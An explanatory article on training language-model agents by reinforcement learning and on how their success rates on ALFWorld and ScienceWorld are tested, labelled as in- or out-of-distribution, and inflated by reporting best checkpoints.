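# How reinforcement-learned language-model agents are tested on unseen task variants, and how far their averaged training results can be trusted

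## How a language-model agent is trained by reinforcement and scored

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by acting in an environment, a simulated world with its own observations, permitted actions and rules. The environment describes the situation in text, the model writes an action, and the environment carries it out and describes the result. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks and receives a reward for each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in higher-reward attempts more likely. Researchers then report the trained agent's success rate, the share of test tasks it completes, usually with separate figures for tasks like those in training and tasks they held back.

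Much of the published evidence on how well these gains carry over comes from two text environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. *DPEPO* (Zhang, 2026) still uses both to compare training methods. The models are mostly small and open, typically from the Qwen2.5 family with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They are much weaker than the best current systems, and findings about them may not hold for larger models or for work outside a text simulation.

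### One household task, turn by turn

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete ALFWorld attempt by a trained model with 7 billion parameters. The model was told to heat some egg and put it on the countertop. The first observation listed a kitchen's fixtures, including nine cabinets, thirteen drawers, two countertops, a fridge and a microwave, but not what was in or on them.

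The agent went to the closed fridge and opened it. It found a bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato inside, but no egg. It went to the first countertop and found an apple, a lettuce and two tomatoes. It then went to the second countertop, which had three eggs, and took one. It went to the microwave, opened it, heated the egg, went back to the first countertop and put the egg down. This completed the task in ten actions.

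At each turn, the prompt contained the task, the two most recent observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of actions the environment would accept. The model wrote out its reasoning and then picked one action from the list. Success depended only on the outcome. At the eighth turn, the model wrote that the egg was on the countertop, although the agent was already carrying it, but still chose the correct action.

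An episode is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to success or a turn limit. Feng and colleagues set the limit at 50 turns, and an episode of that length can exceed 20,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. The policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, is here the language model itself. Because the model samples its words at random from those probabilities, the same agent can solve a task on one try and fail it on the next.

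Rewards in these experiments are sparse, meaning that most turns receive none. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 0 on every turn except the last, which receives 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 if it has not. Feng and colleagues use 10 instead of 1 and subtract 0.1 for an invalid action. Either way, the algorithm receives roughly one piece of information about ten or fifty decisions, with no indication of which ones mattered.

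### From reward to update

Training aims to maximise the expected reward J = E[R(τ)], where τ is an episode, R(τ) its total reward, and E the average over the episodes that the current policy produces. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that J rises:

∇J = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in parameters that would make this action more probable. The formula adds up these changes over the turns of an episode and weights them by the reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a failed episode contributes nothing. A successful episode makes all of its actions more probable and gives the fruitless trip to the fridge the same weight as picking up the egg.

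Such errors cancel only over many episodes, so the estimate is noisy. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* that this high variance contributes to unstable training, and that they chose a refined method for this reason. The usual remedy is to replace the raw reward with an advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. Training then makes actions more probable if their episode went better than expected and less probable if it went worse.

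Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) first tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of episodes and updating the policy several times on that batch. When it is used for language-model agents, the expected reward comes from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict how an episode will turn out from a given situation. Reusing a batch is risky because, after the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the episodes. PPO therefore compares each action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to push their ratio outside a narrow band. In the code of Xu and colleagues, the band is 0.8 to 1.2.

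Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, keeps the clipping and drops the critic. It runs the same task several times from the same starting state and judges each episode against the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Feng et al. and Xi et al. both use groups of eight episodes. If six succeed, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.25/0.43 = 0.58, and each failure has an advantage of −0.75/0.43 = −1.73.

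| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight episodes succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The group takes as much computation as any other but does not move the policy towards success. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of GRPO, handles this by storing only samples with a nonzero advantage and updating the model once enough have accumulated.

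Groups in which every episode has the same outcome are common. Xi and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters that completed 13.2 per cent of ALFWorld test tasks before training and 91.8 per cent after it. If every task had the same chance of success, the probability that all eight episodes of a group fail would be 0.868⁸, or about 0.32, before training. The probability that all eight succeed would be 0.918⁸, or about 0.50, after training. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes uniform groups even more common.

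Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight in the update to tasks that the agent finds very easy or very hard. In a group of eight episodes, it doubles the raw difference from the mean when the group splits evenly, but triples it when one episode differs from the other seven. Feng and colleagues also train agents without the division. However, the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a task with a few successes among many failures then counts for less, although it may be valuable to learn from.

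GRPO also leaves the fridge problem unsolved, since all the actions in an episode share one advantage. Feng and colleagues propose GiGPO, which adds a second comparison. It finds situations that recur across the eight episodes, such as standing in front of the same closed fridge, and compares the rewards that followed the different actions taken there. This needs no extra episodes, but it depends on the same situation occurring more than once.

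### ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a text counterpart to ALFRED, a collection of household tasks in a 3D simulator. The environment has 120 rooms, 30 each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. It has six categories of task: putting an object somewhere, doing the same with two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it in its place. The egg task belongs to the heating category.

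The 3,553 training tasks are divided by type, from 308 that involve examining an object in the light to 813 that involve two objects. Another 140 tasks test the agent in rooms used for training, and 134 test it in new rooms. The agent has only a few high-level commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives its agent ten, and "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" is a single action. The tasks are hard mostly because the agent has to find things and do the steps in the right order.

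*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) tests agents on elementary-school science experiments. It defines 30 types of task in ten topics, including changes of state, electrical circuits, chemical mixtures and genetics. In one task, the agent has to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It has to fetch the fork from the kitchen, carry it to the workshop, and wire it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb. If the bulb lights, the fork conducts and the agent has to put it in a blue box. Otherwise, the fork goes in a green box.

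Each type of task in ScienceWorld has 10 to 1,400 variations, about 7,200 in all, which change the relevant objects, the agent's starting place and the contents of the rooms. At every step, the agent can choose from 25 kinds of action and some 200,000 combinations of action and object, most of them pointless. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), which tests agents in both ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, describes ScienceWorld as a fixed house of ten rooms, where the objects a task needs appear in far less varied places than in ALFWorld. It also finds that ScienceWorld requires more common-sense reasoning.

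ScienceWorld papers score agents differently, so comparing their results takes some care. Wang and colleagues score each attempt from 0 to 1 and give partial credit for intermediate goals such as turning on the stove. Xu and colleagues count only whether the agent finished the task. An agent that half-finishes every task and completes none could average 0.5 on the first scale but would have a success rate of zero on the second.

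### Testing a run, and the error in a success rate

A training run is one complete training of a model. Its seed is the number that initializes the random-number generator, which affects such things as the order of the tasks and the sampling of the model's words. In the ALFWorld experiments of Feng and colleagues, each training step collects eight episodes on each of 16 tasks, or 128 episodes, so a run of 150 steps collects 19,200. Xu and colleagues train for 150 steps on ALFWorld and 120 on ScienceWorld. Each of their ALFWorld runs takes 18 to 31 hours on a server with eight graphics processors, depending on the algorithm and the hardware. Both groups repeat each training with three seeds.

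Every five steps, Xu and colleagues pause training and test the current model, called a checkpoint, on a set of tasks. A run of 150 steps yields about 30 checkpoints, each with its own success rate. The model still samples its words during a test. Feng and colleagues make this sampling less random than in training, but a second test of the same checkpoint could still give a different result.

A success rate is therefore an estimate. Behind it stands a probability p, the chance that this checkpoint completes a task drawn at random from the same source. Each test episode yields a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a result is p(1 − p). The average of N independent episodes has a variance N times smaller, and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and p:

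standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N )

If p is 0.72, close to the 72.3 per cent that PPO agents averaged late in training on ALFWorld in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the standard error with N = 16 is √(0.2016/16) = 0.112, or about 11 percentage points. With N = 134, the full set of ALFWorld tasks in new rooms, it is √(0.2016/134) = 0.039, or about 4 points. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes.

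The smaller test is coarse enough to mislead by itself, since each of its 16 episodes is worth more than 6 percentage points. For an agent with p = 0.72, about one test in four would show at most 9 successes (56 per cent) or at least 14 (87.5 per cent), even if the agent had not changed. Sixteen episodes is probably a realistic test size. Xu and colleagues measured 16 best success rates in their own runs, and all are multiples of 1/48, as they would be if each were an average over three runs tested on 16 episodes.

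A larger test set adds little precision when results are reported by category. Only 17 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks in new rooms involve placing two objects, so the success rate for that category has a standard error of about 11 points at p = 0.72, about the same as for the 16-episode test.

Repeated tries at the same tasks also don't count as new tasks. Xi and colleagues average each score over eight tries, which reduces the error from sampling words. But a task that is hard for the agent tends to be hard on all eight tries, so averaging doesn't remove the error from which tasks ended up in the test set. The formula also describes only one checkpoint of one run. Training again with a different seed produces a different agent with its own p.

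## What counts as an unseen task

The success probability p also depends on where the test tasks come from. An agent that has learned to heat an egg can be tested on the same egg in the same kitchen, a potato in a different kitchen, a tomato it has to cool, or a metal fork in a science workshop. Researchers report scores on all of these as evidence of how well an agent generalises, often under the same name.

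### Four tests

A task category is a kind of goal within an environment, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. A task variant is one instance of a category, with particular objects, places and a starting state. A seen-task test repeats variants from training. An unseen-variant test uses new variants of the training categories. An unseen-category test keeps the same environment but uses categories absent from training, and an unseen-environment test puts the agent in an environment where it never trained.

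The examples below assume an agent whose training tasks in ALFWorld included heating an egg and putting it on the countertop, but never cooling anything.

| Test | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seen-task | Heat the egg in the same kitchen, with every object in its old place | Nothing except the random sampling of the model's words |
| Unseen-variant | Heat a potato and put it on the countertop in a new kitchen | The object, the layout and where things are |
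| Unseen-category | Cool a tomato and put it on the countertop | The goal, and with it the appliance and one of the actions |
| Unseen-environment | Find out in ScienceWorld whether a metal fork conducts electricity | The observations, permitted actions, rules and goals |

The tests on new variants, new categories and new environments are nested. Every task in a new category is also a new variant, and a new environment has its own categories. The generalisation gap is a trained model's score on seen tasks minus its score on a held-out test. One agent therefore has three gaps, and a small gap on new variants does not show that the other two are small.

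An agent can do well on seen tasks from memory alone. If nothing in a kitchen has moved since training, the same ten actions will heat an egg every time, but they fail once objects change places. In the ALFWorld paper, Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent that received no feedback from its surroundings, and it completed none of the evaluation tasks, even in familiar rooms.

### Held out, but from the same distribution

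Suppose that training draws a category c with probability P(c), and then a variant v of that category with probability P(v | c). Let q(c, v) be the probability that the trained agent completes that variant. Its expected success rate on tasks from this source is

S(P) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_v P(v | c) q(c, v)

Suppose a benchmark's designers draw 4,000 variants this way and set 400 aside at random before training. The 400 make an unseen-variant test because none of them appears in training. A statistician would still call the test in-distribution, because the 400 come from the same P as the other 3,600. The term describes the source of the tasks, not whether the agent has seen them.

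A test is out-of-distribution if its tasks come from a distribution Q that differs from the training distribution P. Q may produce the same variants as P in different proportions, or variants that P never produces. In an unseen-category test, P(c) is zero for every category c tested. In an unseen-environment test, the possible observations and actions also differ from those in training.

Writing S_train for the average success rate on the variants used in training, the generalisation gap splits into two parts:

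S_train − S(Q) = [S_train − S(P)] + [S(P) − S(Q)]

S_train − S(P) is how much the agent's success rate drops when it has not met the exact variant before, and S(P) − S(Q) is how much further it drops when the distribution changes. If an agent completes 90 per cent of its training variants, 84 per cent of fresh variants from the same source and 80 per cent of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, then 6 points of the 10-point gap come from memorisation and 4 from the change in distribution.

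The effect of the shift can also be negative. If the unfamiliar rooms were easier and the agent scored 91 per cent there, the gap would be −1 point, even though 6 points of its training score still came from memory. Most papers report only two of the three scores needed to separate the effect of memory from that of the shift.

### One label, several tests

Xu and colleagues use "IID" for seen variants and categories, and "OOD" for unseen variants within seen categories. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls its test sets "Seen" and "Unseen", and likewise describes new variations of familiar tasks as out-of-distribution.

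Others use a stricter definition. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called LaMer to learn from several successive attempts at a task. They trained it on four of ALFWorld's six task categories and called held-out tasks from those four in-distribution. Their out-of-distribution tasks came from the other two categories, cooling an object and placing two objects.

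In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) split each environment's tasks into two non-overlapping sets, train on one and test on the other, and call this "in-domain" (ID). They use "out-of-domain" (OOD) only for environments outside the training set.

| Source | Name for an unseen-variant test | What "out-of-distribution" or "OOD" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | OOD | New variants |
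| Zhen and colleagues | Unseen, out-of-distribution | New variants |
| Jiang and colleagues | In-distribution | New categories |
| Liu and colleagues | In-domain (ID) | New environments |

An agent's good score on ALFWorld tasks in new rooms would thus count as an out-of-distribution result in one paper and an in-distribution result in another. Liu and colleagues note that much of the reported evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from held-out cases in a familiar domain.

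The ALFWorld software probably contributed to the confusion. Shridhar and colleagues designed its seen set to measure in-distribution generalisation and its unseen set to measure out-of-distribution generalisation. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) lists the matching configuration settings as "eval_in_distribution" (140 tasks) and "eval_out_of_distribution" (134 tasks), so a researcher who runs the standard evaluation gets a score already labelled as one or the other.

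### New rooms in ALFWorld

ALFWorld takes its division of tasks from ALFRED, the collection of household tasks it builds on. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) assigned 108 of the 120 rooms to training, 4 to validation in unseen rooms and 8 to a final test. ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks all take place in the 4 unseen validation rooms.

This limits what a score on the unseen tasks can show. ALFRED has four types of room, so the four unseen rooms are presumably a kitchen, a bedroom, a bathroom and a living room. If so, all 44 heating and cooling tasks in the unseen set share one kitchen. The standard error of about 4 points for 134 tasks measures the uncertainty about how well the agent would do on more tasks like these in the same rooms. It doesn't account for which rooms the designers happened to hold out, and an oddly arranged kitchen could affect the results on a third of the tasks.

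A task set in a new room can still come from the same distribution. *EnactOpt* (2026), a study that improves the software around a model, randomly splits the 108 training rooms into two pools of 54 and selects 30 tasks from each, one set for development and the other for validation. The validation tasks span 20 rooms, none of which the development tasks use. They are still in-distribution in the statistical sense, because chance alone decided which rooms went into which pool.

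The 140 tasks in the seen set also differ slightly from the training tasks. Each combines a category, object, destination and room that occur together in training, but the objects are in different places and quantities. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of two blue pencils on a shelf, where training had three red pencils in a drawer. By the definitions above, the seen set is therefore an unseen-variant test with a very small shift. Papers generally use its score as the seen-task score, which is a reasonable approximation, but that score excludes any advantage from remembering exact starting states. The difference between the seen and unseen scores can therefore understate the full generalisation gap.

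For a text agent, new rooms differ only modestly from familiar ones. The commands and the sentence templates of the observations stay the same, and a microwave still heats an egg. The agent has to search a different set of cabinets and drawers for the object. ALFRED was also designed to test whether an agent that sees images recognises unfamiliar-looking objects, but a text agent avoids most of that difficulty because its observation simply reads "mug 1".

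The unseen rooms may not be harder than the familiar ones. Shridhar and colleagues trained a small agent to imitate an expert and tested it in the text version of ALFWorld. When it always chose its most probable words, it completed 16 per cent of training tasks, 19 per cent of seen tasks and 22 per cent of unseen tasks. A version trained only on cooling tasks completed 46 per cent of training tasks, 50 per cent of seen tasks and 76 per cent of unseen tasks, though the last figure is imprecise because there are only 21 unseen cooling tasks.

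Models that weren't trained in ALFWorld offer another check, because neither set is more familiar to them. In results that Xu and colleagues take from an earlier paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o completes 57.3 per cent of the seen tasks and 66.0 per cent of the unseen ones. Two other untrained models also do better on the unseen set. But Zhen and colleagues list 67.3 per cent on seen tasks and 65.1 per cent on unseen ones for the older GPT-4. With 140 seen and 134 unseen tasks, the standard error of such a difference is about 6 points, so these comparisons don't establish which set is easier. They show that a gap of a few points, or the lack of one, may come from the tasks rather than from training.

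The mix of categories also differs. Placing two objects accounts for 22.9 per cent of training tasks, 17.1 per cent of seen tasks and 12.7 per cent of unseen tasks. An agent that completes half of these two-object tasks and 90 per cent of everything else, in every room, would score 80.8 per cent on the training mix, 83.1 per cent on the seen set and 84.9 per cent on the unseen set. It would appear to do better on unseen tasks even though its ability in each category was the same. Reporting success rates by category avoids this problem, but the samples are very small.

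### New substances in ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld changes nearly the opposite things. The agent stays in the same ten locations, though their contents vary, but some substances, animals and plants appear only in the development and test sets. Wang and colleagues ensure this by sorting the variations of each task rather than splitting them at random, with 50 per cent going to training, 25 per cent to development and 25 per cent to testing.

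A ScienceWorld test on these sets is an unseen-variant test that keeps every category familiar but deliberately changes P(v | c). The change can also affect how the task works. The simulator gives each material its own melting, boiling and combustion points, so a routine for melting one substance may not melt another. In ALFWorld, by contrast, a new countertop behaves exactly like an old one. The ScienceWorld shift therefore seems larger, though there is no common scale for measuring the two.

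Later papers often use only part of the benchmark. Zhen and colleagues train on 1,483 of ScienceWorld's roughly 7,200 task variations and test on 194 seen and 211 unseen ones. Their unseen set covers 24 of the 30 task types, with four to ten variations of each. A "seen" score on ScienceWorld can mean different things in different papers, because Wang and colleagues' division has no seen test set and anyone who wants one has to construct it. Tasks drawn from the training half would be familiar in every respect, while tasks from the development set could involve a substance the agent had never handled.

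### Borderline cases

Some tests change only the difficulty of a task. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and on Minesweeper, then tested them with more boxes or more mines. The rules, actions and goal stay the same, so this is an unseen-variant test. It is also out-of-distribution if training never included that many boxes or mines. Such tests let the experimenter increase the difficulty in steps and see where performance starts to fall.

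Task categories are also partly a matter of convention. ALFWorld lists placing one object and placing two objects as separate categories, although placing two requires no additional kinds of action. If its designers had treated the two-object task as a harder version of the one-object task, Jiang and colleagues' out-of-distribution test on two-object tasks would count as an unseen-variant test. Cooling is easier to justify as a separate category because it requires a different command and appliance from heating. The boundaries between environments are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues give shopping on Amazon and on eBay as an example of generalisation within a domain, although the two sites have different pages and menus.

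Rewording an instruction does not change the task. Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent on goals written from templates, then tested it on goals that people had written for ALFRED. These contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns that were absent from training, such as "chill" and "rag". If the room, the objects and the condition for success are all familiar, this is a seen-task test under the definitions above. But the agent's input is new, and its policy responds to that input. It is clearer to treat wording as a separate source of variation, with its own distribution P(w | c, v) for the wording w of a given task. Evaluators can then change the task, the wording or both, and should report which they changed.

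A good score on a shifted test proves little if the test is easier than training. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on demonstrations of optimal decisions in a small energy-management problem. This was supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but the problem of interpreting the test is the same. The energy level runs from 0 to 9, and at each step the agent chooses to work or charge. Working earns a reward equal to the current level divided by 9 and, with probability r, lowers the level by one. Charging gives a reward of −0.02 and, with probability r, raises the level by one.

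The value of r was between 0.5 and 1 in training and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the out-of-distribution test, so the ranges don't overlap. Zhang and colleagues measured the optimality gap, the share of the best achievable reward that the agent failed to collect.

| Steps per task | Gap on the training range of r | Gap on the shifted range of r |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 15% | 6% |
| 15 | 15% | 7% |

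The agent did better on the unfamiliar range at every length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those tasks may be easier, because a lower r makes the energy level change less often. A rough calculation supports this. Compare working throughout with charging once and then working for the remaining n steps. At level s, charging gives up s/9 now and costs 0.02, but leaves the level 2r higher on average at each later step, if one ignores the limits at 0 and 9. It pays when

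2rn/9 > s/9 + 0.02

At the start of a five-step task, n is 4. With r = 0.75, the middle of the training range, charging is the better first move at levels 0 to 5. With r = 0.4, the middle of the shifted range, it is better only at levels 0 to 3. An agent that always works would make the wrong first move at six of the ten levels in the training case and at four in the shifted case. Dividing by the best achievable reward doesn't remove this difference in difficulty. Scores for a random policy or an untrained model on both ranges would indicate how large it is.

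Finally, a task left out of reinforcement learning may still be familiar from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. ALFWorld has been public since 2020, so the pretraining text of more recent models may include its task files or transcripts of attempts. Even without them, the text contains plenty about where people keep eggs and what microwaves do. The model that Jiang and colleagues used could already complete 42.8 per cent of the cooling tasks before any training in ALFWorld. Cooling was an "unseen category" in that reinforcement learning did not include it, but the agent didn't have to learn the idea of cooling from scratch.

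The earlier stage can also be a deliberate part of the experiment. Liu and colleagues used four environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, Sokoban and the simulated online shop WebShop. Their base model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so it had almost no performance there to lose. They therefore prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4 per cent. The other learned from expert demonstrations in ScienceWorld, mixed with self-generated attempts at tasks in ALFWorld and WebShop.

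Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning in one environment and the other three as the out-of-domain test. An agent that started from the demonstration-trained model and continued in Sokoban had already encountered all three test environments before reinforcement learning began. This kind of test mostly measures whether further training damages an ability the agent already has, so Liu and colleagues describe their work as focused on prevention.

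## Best score and converged score

Researchers test an agent at many checkpoints during training. With about 30 checkpoints in each of three runs, an experiment produces about 90 success rates. A results table usually shows one number per method, so researchers either take the highest success rate in each run or average the rates from late in training. For the same three runs, the two numbers can differ by more than 20 percentage points.

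### Two ways to summarise a run

Let ŝ(r, t) be the measured success rate of run r at checkpoint t, and let R be the number of runs. The best-checkpoint score, or best score, averages the highest rate of each run:

best score = (1/R) Σᵣ maxₜ ŝ(r, t)

The converged score uses only a window Wᵣ of checkpoints, after performance in run r has levelled off. If the window contains nᵣ checkpoints,

converged score = (1/R) Σᵣ (1/nᵣ) Σ ŝ(r, t), with the inner sum over the checkpoints t in Wᵣ

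The best score takes the maximum first and the average second. Reversing the order gives a different number, as in this invented example with success rates in per cent:

| | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Run 2 | 90 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Run 3 | 70 | 75 | 95 | 95 |
| Average of the runs | 73.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 91.7 |

The best score is the average of the highest rates the three runs reach, each taken at whatever step it occurs. It is 91.7 per cent, although the average of the runs never rises above 80 per cent. The best score can't be lower than the peak of the averaged curve, because no run's rate at any step exceeds that run's own maximum. The two numbers are equal only if all the runs reach their maximum at the same step.

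### Why the highest of many tests is too high

The same inequality applies to chance. Let p(t) be the true probability of success at checkpoint t, and imagine repeating all the tests of one run many times. The average result of each test would be p(t), but the average of the highest results would be larger:

E[maxₜ ŝ(t)] ≥ maxₜ p(t)

Each checkpoint's test score includes sampling error, so picking the highest score favors lucky checkpoints as well as good ones, and the best score tends to be too high. This bias grows with the number of checkpoints tested, because another score can raise the maximum but never lower it. It also grows as the tests get smaller, because scores on smaller tests vary more by chance.

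If the true rate is the same at every checkpoint, the bias is roughly a constant times the standard error of one test. The constant is 1.27 for the best of 6 independent tests and 2.04 for the best of 30. Going from 6 tests to 30 increases the bias by about 60 per cent, and cutting the episodes per test to a quarter doubles it. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise but not the bias, because each run's maximum is too high by about the same amount.

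Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, gave a formula for the expected best of n results. Their subject was the search for good training settings, where researchers train a model many times and report the best one. If the n results are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that all of them are at most v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, so

E[best of n] = Σᵥ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

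One experiment compared a simple classifier (logistic regression) with a neural network on a sentiment task, using 50 random trials of each. The simple classifier had the higher expected best score with fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. A best score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many trials produced it.

In practice, P has to be estimated from the existing results, which introduces an error in the other direction. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the resulting estimate is biased and tends to be too low. Suppose two trials give 60 and 80 per cent. The formula assigns each value a probability of one half and allows for drawing the 60 twice, so it puts the expected best of two at 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 80 = 75 per cent. But the two trials are themselves one sample of a best of two, and that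 sample gave 80. Tang and colleagues also derive an unbiased estimator.

### PPO with and without EPO

Xu and colleagues report both scores, so their experiment helps show how much the choice matters. They compared PPO and GRPO with versions that add their method, EPO, which discourages large swings in how random the model's choices are. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on ALFWorld and one with 7 billion on ScienceWorld, because smaller models failed to converge. They ran each combination with three seeds and tested it on both seen and unseen variants.

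For PPO on ALFWorld's seen tasks, the two scores rank the methods in opposite orders:

| Method | Best score | Converged score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 72.3% | 23.5 points |
| PPO+EPO | 85.4% | 73.4% | 12.0 points |

Plain PPO leads by 10.4 points on the best score, but PPO+EPO leads by 1.1 points on the converged score. A reader who saw only the best scores would conclude that EPO made the agent considerably worse.

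How much of this is luck depends on the size of the tests. If each test had 16 episodes, as seems likely from the scores, PPO's best score is 46 successes out of 48 and PPO+EPO's is 41, so the 10-point lead is a difference of five episodes.

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 72.3 per cent at every checkpoint, so that nothing changes between tests except luck. A single 16-episode test then has about a 14 per cent chance of showing 14 or more successes. The chance that at least one of six tests does so is 1 − 0.862⁶, or 59 per cent, and for 30 tests it is 99 per cent. Applying the formula for the expected maximum to tests of different sizes gives:

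| Episodes per test | Expected result of one test | Expected best of 6 | Expected best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.3% | 86% | 93% |
| 134 | 72.3% | 77% | 80% |
| 500 | 72.3% | 75% | 76% |

With 16 episodes per test, an agent whose underlying success rate never rises above 72.3 per cent could thus have a best score of 86 or 93 per cent. This calculation assumes that each test uses new tasks. If every test used the same 16 tasks, their difficulty would shift all the results in the same direction, and the best score would stand out less from the rest.

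A run has about 30 tests, but the early ones are unlikely to produce the best score because the agent is still weak. Six tests fall from step 125 to step 150, when Xu and colleagues consider performance on ALFWorld to have levelled off. Neither 30 nor 6 is exactly the right number of tests to use when estimating how much luck raises the best score. PPO+EPO's best score, 85.4 per cent, is about what luck alone would produce over those six.

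PPO's 95.8 per cent is harder to explain this way. If the true rate stayed at 72.3 per cent, three runs would reach 46 successes out of 48 about 1 time in 200 if each run were tested six times, and about 1 time in 5 if each were tested 30 times. Since the early tests add little to that chance, PPO probably had some checkpoints with a true rate well above 72.3 per cent and then lost part of that ability.

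A method whose success rate swings more gets a higher best score even if its average is the same. For example, an agent might be tested on 16 episodes at each of six checkpoints, three with a true success rate of 60 per cent and three with a true rate of 85 per cent. Its average would be 72.5 per cent and its expected best score 92 per cent. A steady agent at 72.5 per cent would have an expected best score of only 86 per cent. Plain PPO's high best score and ordinary converged score fit this pattern of instability, which EPO aims to reduce.

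This also means that reporting every method's best checkpoint biases the results unequally if one method's scores vary more than another's. *SPG* (2025), which presents a method for training language models that fill in masked text, reports best checkpoints and calls this a widely used protocol in reinforcement learning for language models. It makes the common argument that the comparison is fair because every method gets the same treatment. In a better check, its researchers split the test set in half at random, chose checkpoints on one half and reported accuracy on the other. Their method still outperformed the others.

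The converged scores don't show which method is better on ALFWorld either. Each method's score averages 288 episodes, from three runs with six tests of 16 episodes each. Even if the three runs were equally good, the standard error would be about 2.6 points for each score and about 3.7 for the difference, so a lead of 1.1 points is well within the error. Xu and colleagues call the two methods' results on ALFWorld's seen tasks comparable, and say EPO's advantage there is steadier success on unseen variants. For the seen tasks, "comparable" is the safer reading, and the best scores give no good reason to reject it.

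### The same problem in other experiments

*BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of score for simulated humanoid robots doing household tasks. The agents are not language models, but the tests are probably much larger than those on ALFWorld, with 100 episodes at each of about 20 checkpoints. The peak score is the score of each run's best checkpoint, averaged over three runs. The paper compares this with the average over each run's last five checkpoints.

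| Task | Method | Peak score | Last-five average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one plate | ACT | 70.0% | 60.1% |
| Move one plate | Diffusion Policy | 67.3% | 61.7% |
| Close a drawer | ACT | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Close a dishwasher | DEAS | 97.0% | 27.2% |

ACT and Diffusion Policy both learn by imitating human demonstrations. On the plate task, ACT has the higher peak score but Diffusion Policy has the higher late average, so their ranking again depends on which score is used. Averaged over nine tasks, the difference between peak score and late average ranges from 5.5 points for Diffusion Policy to 13.6 for DEAS, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on a fixed set of demonstrations.

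ACT succeeds almost every time on the drawer task, so p(1 − p) is close to zero and sampling error barely raises its best score. On the dishwasher task, DEAS drops from 97.0 to 27.2 per cent, which is far too large a change to be sampling error with 100 episodes per test. DEAS learned to close the dishwasher and then mostly lost the ability. A large gap between best and late scores can therefore reflect the training method rather than luck, but a reader needs both scores and the test size to tell.

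*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training models on one or a few graphics processors, gives a smaller example of a promising checkpoint scoring lower when tested again. The checkpoint, from a language-model agent that answers questions by searching, scored 66.7 and 41.7 per cent on about 36 questions from each of two collections. On 500 questions, it scored 55.6 and 35.0 per cent.

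Both drops are smaller than the margin of about 16 points that Verma calculates for a 36-question test, so neither is surprising by itself, and selection would produce drops rather than gains. Larger tests can still have other sources of error. Two later evaluations of another checkpoint, each with 500 questions per collection, gave overall averages of 30.8 and about 23.1 per cent. Sampling error doesn't easily explain the difference, and Verma leaves it unresolved.

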